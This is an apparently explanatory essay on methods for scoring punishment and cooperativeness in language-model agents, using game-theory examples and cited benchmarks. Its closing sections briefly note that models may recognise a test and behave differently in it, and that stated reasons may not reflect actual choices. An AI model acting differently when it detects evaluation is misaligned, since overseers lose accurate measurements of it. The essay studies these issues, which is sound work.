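On these figures, Tit For Tat ranks far above Joss for cooperation but below it as a good partner. This reversal may not be real. Tit For Tat can never defect more often than its partner unless some moves are flipped by mistake, so its good partner rating should otherwise be 100%, as it is in the library's example. Singh and colleagues do not mention any flipped moves. Their table also gives Always Cooperate a forgiveness rate of 0, although by their definition it forgives every defection it meets. An evaluator should check these figures before using them for rankings.

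The retaliation column does not distinguish Always Defect from Tit For Tat, and better data would not change this. Singh and colleagues count a retaliation whenever a player defects right after its partner has defected. Always Defect does this every time, so its rate is correctly listed as 100%, the same as Tit For Tat's. If an evaluator used this rate as p in the additive score with a weight of 1, Always Cooperate would score 1 + 0 and Always Defect would score 0 + 1, a tie. At any higher weight, Always Defect would rank above Always Cooperate.

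## Can an evaluation score punishment without fixing one sign?

A score that gives punishment a single weight treats all punishment alike, whether it deters a defector, targets a contributor or is far harsher than deterrence requires. To avoid this, evaluators can judge whether a punishment is proportionate, mark an agent down for punishing too little or too much, report punishment on a separate scale, or measure only how the agent's conduct affects welfare.

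Three imaginary agents help to compare these methods. All contribute 20 tokens in every round of the four-player game. The unconditional cooperator never punishes. The proportionate punisher spends 4 tokens punishing each defector, which takes away exactly the 12 tokens that a player gains by not contributing. The indiscriminate punisher spends 4 tokens punishing each of the other players, whatever they did.

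### Choosing a punishment to fit the offence

In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) collected short scenarios in which someone has broken an agreement or done unjustified harm, and another party must choose the punishment. In one, a knight breaks his ruler's rules soon after swearing loyalty to her. The language model chooses between a harsh, a proportionate and a lenient punishment. Chan and colleagues reason that a lenient punishment may not deter, while a harsh one may do more harm than is needed to deter. On this view, more punishment is better up to the proportionate option and worse beyond it.

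The tested models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which is now several generations old. Among the versions trained to follow instructions, larger models were more likely to choose the proportionate punishment. Versions without that training showed no clear trend with size. In open conversation, however, the newest model recommended the lenient punishment in 7 of 9 dialogues. This figure is rough because the dialogues covered only three scenarios, but it suggests that a model's choice from a list can differ from the advice it gives freely.

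Chan and colleagues counted both lenient and proportionate advice as cooperative, so an unconditional cooperator scores as well as a proportionate punisher, and only harshness lowers the score. The models gave much the same answers whether a scenario described a single meeting or an endless series of them. Deterrence depends on future meetings, so if the models recommended proportionate punishment to deter defection, their answers should have differed. They may instead have picked up conventional ideas of fairness from their training text.

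Valid scenarios were hard to produce. Crowdworkers wrote 99 punishment scenarios, and the researchers kept 94, many after editing. A language model wrote another 400, and hired checkers accepted 294. The most common faults were an incoherent story, no disproportionate option, and a punisher with no authority to punish. The researchers rechecked 20 of the punishment scenarios and disagreed with the checkers about 30% of them. If that rate held for all 294, about 88 would be faulty. Half of the checkers' errors came from wrongly accepting a punishment as lenient, which is the judgement the test depends on. For the prisoner's dilemma, the error rate was 85%.

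Chan and colleagues also tried using a language model as the checker on 30 punishment scenarios. With one set of questions, it accepted 16 scenarios, none of them faulty, while crowdworkers accepted 25, including 4 faulty ones. With another set, it accepted all four faulty scenarios.

Of the three imaginary agents, the unconditional cooperator would choose the lenient option every time, because the test doesn't let it decline to punish. The proportionate punisher would choose the proportionate option. The indiscriminate punisher's fixed penalty would look harsh for small offences, lenient for grave ones and proportionate for those in between. Every scenario has a wrongdoer, so the test wouldn't reveal that this agent also punishes the innocent unless it added scenarios in which the accused has done nothing wrong.

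A deeper objection is that evaluators must decide what a punishment should be proportionate to. Chan and colleagues define their options by the harm done, but justify them by deterrence, which depends on what the offender gained. In the four-player game, a defector who withholds 20 tokens costs the other three players 24 tokens in total but gains only 12. A punishment equal to the harm is therefore twice what deterrence requires if every defection is detected. If only half are detected, deterrence requires the full 24 tokens. A punishment can be harsh by one standard and proportionate by another, so the evaluator has to state which standard applies.

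### Penalising both too little and too much

Most tests of ability assume that more is better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this assumption is wrong for propensities, since an agent can fail a task by having too little of a tendency or too much. They give each task a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and model the probability that an agent with propensity θ succeeds as

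P = A · σ(s(θ − l)) · σ(s(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when x is 0. The first σ term is therefore small when the agent's propensity is well below the lower bound, and the second is small when it is well above the upper bound. The number s sets how sharply success falls off. Writing r for half the width of the interval and a for a basic steepness, the researchers set

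s = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(sr)².

With these choices, the probability is exactly 1 in the middle of the interval and roughly one half at each bound. If a task has no upper bound, the second σ term disappears and more of the propensity is always better, as with an ability. If it has no lower bound, less is always better. The formula therefore includes fixed positive and negative signs as special cases.

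We can apply the formula to punitiveness, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not. Suppose the scale runs from −3, for an agent that never punishes, to 3, for one that punishes harshly on the slightest excuse. In one task, the agent faces a defector who would reform after a moderate punishment, so the bounds are −1 and 1. In another, everybody has contributed and the agent should punish nobody. Any amount of restraint is acceptable, so we need only an upper bound, which we can set at 1. With a = 1, the probabilities of success are as follows.

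| Punitiveness (θ) | Defector who would reform | Everybody contributed |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (unconditional cooperator) | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 0 (proportionate punisher) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 3 (harsh punisher) | 0.005 | 0.12 |

The proportionate punisher does far better than the unconditional cooperator in one task and somewhat worse in the other. The evaluator can therefore score both tasks without giving punishment the same sign in each.

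To measure an agent, the evaluator gives it many tasks with different bounds and finds the θ that makes its successes and failures most probable. This fails for the indiscriminate punisher, which responds correctly to every defector and wrongly to every contributor. If it faces equal numbers of the two tasks above, the best-fitting θ is about 0.57. At that value, the formula predicts it will spare contributors 61% of the time, although it never does. One number cannot describe an agent that is moderate towards defectors and far too harsh towards everyone else. The evaluator would need to measure its punitiveness towards each group separately. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that some propensities may need two numbers.

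The researchers tested the method on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They told language models to lean one way or the other, to seven different degrees. The measured propensities mostly matched what the models were told, with correlations of 0.9 or more in most cases. This shows the method can detect a tendency that researchers have deliberately induced, which is easier than measuring one a model acquired in training. A language model set the bounds, following written instructions. For punitiveness, those instructions would have to specify how much punishment is right in each situation, so the disagreement about punishment would become a disagreement about where to set the bounds.

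*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach in a larger set of tests. Its 8,376 multiple-choice questions, released in October 2026, cover 28 propensities, including cooperativeness but not punitiveness. The cooperativeness scale runs from −3, for an agent that refuses to work with others even when its survival depends on doing so, to 3, for one that helps others even when the consequences are catastrophic. In one question near the top of the scale, another department has failed an audit and asks the agent to sign a false statement sharing the blame. An unconditional cooperator would fail such questions because it always agrees.

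Each question in the battery penalises error in only one direction, so its sign is fixed. Excess and deficiency both count against an agent only because some questions penalise helping too readily and others penalise refusing too readily. Success is also judged by the goal stated in the question, not by the welfare of everybody affected. If the goal were to maximise one's own tokens in a single round of the public goods game, contributing would count as a mistake. An evaluator who added punitiveness would have to state goals that include the group.

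Romero and colleagues had a second language model work out the bounds of each question without seeing the intended ones. It matched both bounds exactly in 62% of the cooperativeness questions and came within one level in 97%. Across the whole battery, the figures were 31% and 83%. The same written scales guided both the questions and the checking, so this agreement shows that the battery is consistent, not that it measures the right thing. The researchers did not estimate any AI system's propensities.

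### Reporting punishment separately

An evaluator can report punishment alongside cooperation and let the reader decide how much punishment is right. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for eleven language models and 50 people who played 24 games. Another model reads the reason an agent gives for each decision and separately rates several kinds of intent from 0 to 1, including prosocial, punishment and forgiveness intent. An agent that says it is punishing for the good of the group can therefore rate high on both prosocial and punishment intent. A vengeful agent would rate high only on punishment intent, provided it stated its motive honestly.

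The benchmark also records how often agents retaliate and forgive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another game, players first vote on a minimum contribution and on the strength of sanctions, then contribute and may punish one another. Punishing costs 1 unit and takes 0, 1 or 2 from the target, depending on the vote. Evaluators can therefore observe costly punishment separately from withdrawal, and see whether an agent votes for sanctions but leaves others to carry them out.

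Separate ratings of an agent's stated motives can give some warning of a defection that the record of moves does not. In one ten-round match, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, for a cooperation rate of 90%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the prosocial motive in its stated reasons fell from 88 in the first three rounds to 71 in the next six and 28 in the last, while self-interest rose from 34 to 63 and then 94. But an agent's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, and Xie and colleagues claim only to measure stated reasoning. An agent's average rating for punishment intent also depends on how many defectors it met.

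Counting moves avoids the problem of stated reasons. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, had a language model with 12 billion parameters play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against partners that followed fixed rules. They calculated four rates:

- The troublemaking rate is how often the agent defects after its partner has cooperated, measured against a partner that always cooperates.
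- The exploitability rate is how often it cooperates with a partner that always defects.
- The forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates once a partner that plays at random has returned to cooperating after a defection.
- The retaliation rate is how often it answers a random partner's defection by defecting.

Retaliation here means withdrawing cooperation, so the closest equivalents of the three imaginary agents are a player that always cooperates, one that plays tit-for-tat and one that always defects.

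| Player | Troublemaking | Exploitability | Forgiveness | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat and the player that always defects have the same retaliation rate, but the troublemaking and forgiveness rates tell them apart.

Ong and colleagues then altered the model's internal activity to make it behave more agreeably. Its median retaliation rate fell from 1 to 0.25 and its forgiveness rate rose from 0 to 0.75, but its exploitability rate also rose, from 0 to 0.44. When two agreeable copies played each other and exchanged messages, they served 60% fewer years in prison (the game's payoffs) in total than two unaltered copies. But agreeable models tended to serve longer sentences themselves. A single cooperativeness score would have shown the change as either an improvement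 or a decline, even though whether it helps or harms depends on the other player.

Without a single rank, readers have no clear answer to which agent is best. They can be sure one agent is better than another only if it does at least as well on every scale that matters and better on at least one. A reader who wants low exploitability can choose tit-for-tat over the player that always cooperates without deciding whether retaliation is good, because the two tie on troublemaking and forgiveness. Tit-for-tat does not beat the player that always defects on every scale, because it is slightly more exploitable, and a reader who cared only about exploitability would choose the player that always defects.

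Separate scales also make it easier for developers to advertise whichever result suits them, and they leave regulators without a single figure to limit. Setting a limit on each scale partly solves this. If an evaluator required troublemaking below 0.2, exploitability below 0.2 and forgiveness above 0.8, only tit-for-tat would pass. But readers tend to want a ranking, and Xie and colleagues also combine their measures into overall scores that rank the models.

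### Measuring the change in welfare

An evaluator can also score an agent by its effect on the group's welfare rather than by its behavior. To do this, the evaluator can adapt Alsobay and colleagues' method of comparing matched games. The evaluator records the group's welfare with the agent in it, then replaces the agent with one that contributes and never punishes, and records welfare again. The difference is the agent's score. Repeating this with different partners and rules shows where the agent's punishing helps.

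Suppose the agent plays T rounds of the four-player game with three scripted partners, d of whom start as defectors. A defector starts to contribute in the round after being punished and never defects again. In each round, the record falsely shows each contributing partner as a defector with probability e. Punishing one player costs the group 16 tokens, 4 from the punisher and 12 from the target, and each reformed defector adds 12 tokens to welfare in every later round. The proportionate punisher's expected score is then

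d[12(T − 1) − 16] − 16e(3T − d).

The first part of the score is the gain from reforming defectors, minus the tokens lost in punishing them. The second is the loss from punishing contributors by mistake. The table below gives the score in seven settings.

| Partners | Rounds | False records | Unconditional cooperator | Proportionate punisher | Indiscriminate punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three contributors | 10 | None | 0 | 0 | −480 |
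| Three contributors | 10 | 10% | 0 | −48 | −480 |
| One defector | 1 | None | 0 | −16 | −48 |
| One defector | 10 | None | 0 | 92 | −372 |
| One defector | 10 | 10% | 0 | 46 | −372 |
| Three defectors | 10 | 10% | 0 | 233 | −156 |
| One defector who never reforms | 10 | None | 0 | −160 | −480 |

The unconditional cooperator always scores 0 because it behaves like the agent used for comparison. If the evaluator compared each agent with a defector instead, contributing would count too, and the unconditional cooperator would have a positive score. The indiscriminate punisher has a negative score everywhere, even though the example assumes that defectors reform after it punishes them. They would actually have little reason to reform, since it punishes contributors just as heavily.

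Whether the proportionate punisher's score is positive or negative depends on the number of rounds, the rate of false records, and the share of partners who start as defectors. With one defector and accurate records, the score is negative in games of one or two rounds and positive in longer games. With one defector and ten rounds, it becomes negative once more than about 20% of contributions are wrongly recorded as defections. With 10% false records and ten rounds, it is positive only if more than about 17% of partners start as defectors. The agent follows the same rule throughout, so these changes come entirely from the setting.

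If the evaluator averages the settings into one number, the choice of settings decides the sign. With 10% false records and ten rounds, the proportionate punisher averages about −1 if half of the groups have one defector and the rest have none, and about 22 if three-quarters have one. The evaluator therefore has to publish the result for each setting, or justify the mix by the conditions in which people will use the agent. Scripted partners are a further weakness, because punishers score well if the script makes defectors always reform and badly if they never do.

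Total welfare also doesn't show who gains, since it can be high even when a defector exploits an unconditional cooperator. Ong and colleagues cite *Welfare Diplomacy*, a 2023 benchmark by Mukobi and colleagues, as evidence of this danger. Its language models tended to cooperate, but deceptive opponents easily exploited them. An evaluator who scores outcomes should include partners that try to exploit the agent, and report the agent's own payoff next to the total.

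### Do results from simple games carry over?

All four methods can produce precise numbers that predict little about real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives four reasons to doubt that cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma predicts cooperation elsewhere. First, the games are too simple, but in more complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Second, language models react to wording that should not matter, and have probably seen the classic games in training. Third, they do not pursue goals very strategically, so what looks like cooperation may be incompetence. Fourth, they may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

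The essay doesn't measure how well games predict conduct outside them, so it justifies caution about games but doesn't show that they are useless. The experiments described earlier support some of its reasons, since small changes to a prompt greatly changed how some models played. The GPT-3 models also didn't adjust their play to whether a meeting would be repeated, which fits the claim that language models were not strategic, though only for models of that time. When more capable models cooperate, incompetence is a less likely explanation, but such models may also be better at recognising tests.

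These doubts apply more to some of the four methods than to others. Choosing from three punishments in a written scenario is easy to recognise as a test, and the answer has no consequences for the model. Scenarios can at least cover more varied situations than a single game, but the high error rates show that they are hard to write well.

Some evidence suggests that the interval method helps predict results on new material. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a language model would answer correctly, using the abilities that each question demands. Adding the bounds for three propensities slightly improved its predictions on six existing benchmarks, each kept out of training in turn. The average gain was 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was statistically significant. But the questions came from sources such as law-school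 and civil-service exams, so this result is almost no evidence that the method can predict how an agent will treat a defector.

The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends studying particular properties of agents in many different tasks, and separate scales come closest to this. Its list has separate entries for sanctioning on behalf of others, using threats, wanting others to do worse, and being easy to exploit. The foundation does not call any of these good or bad in general, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. But reporting four rates instead of one does not make them more realistic if they all come from one game.

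Outcome scoring depends most heavily on the game, since the payoffs and the partners' scripts determine the result. The foundation still sees simulations as a way to check predictions about how agents with certain properties will affect a group. An evaluator could measure in varied tasks whether an agent spares contributors, limits its penalties and stops punishing defectors who reform, then predict the change in welfare and test the prediction in a simulation. To find out whether the scores hold outside simulations, the evaluator would need to compare them with how the same agents in actual use treat partners who break agreements.
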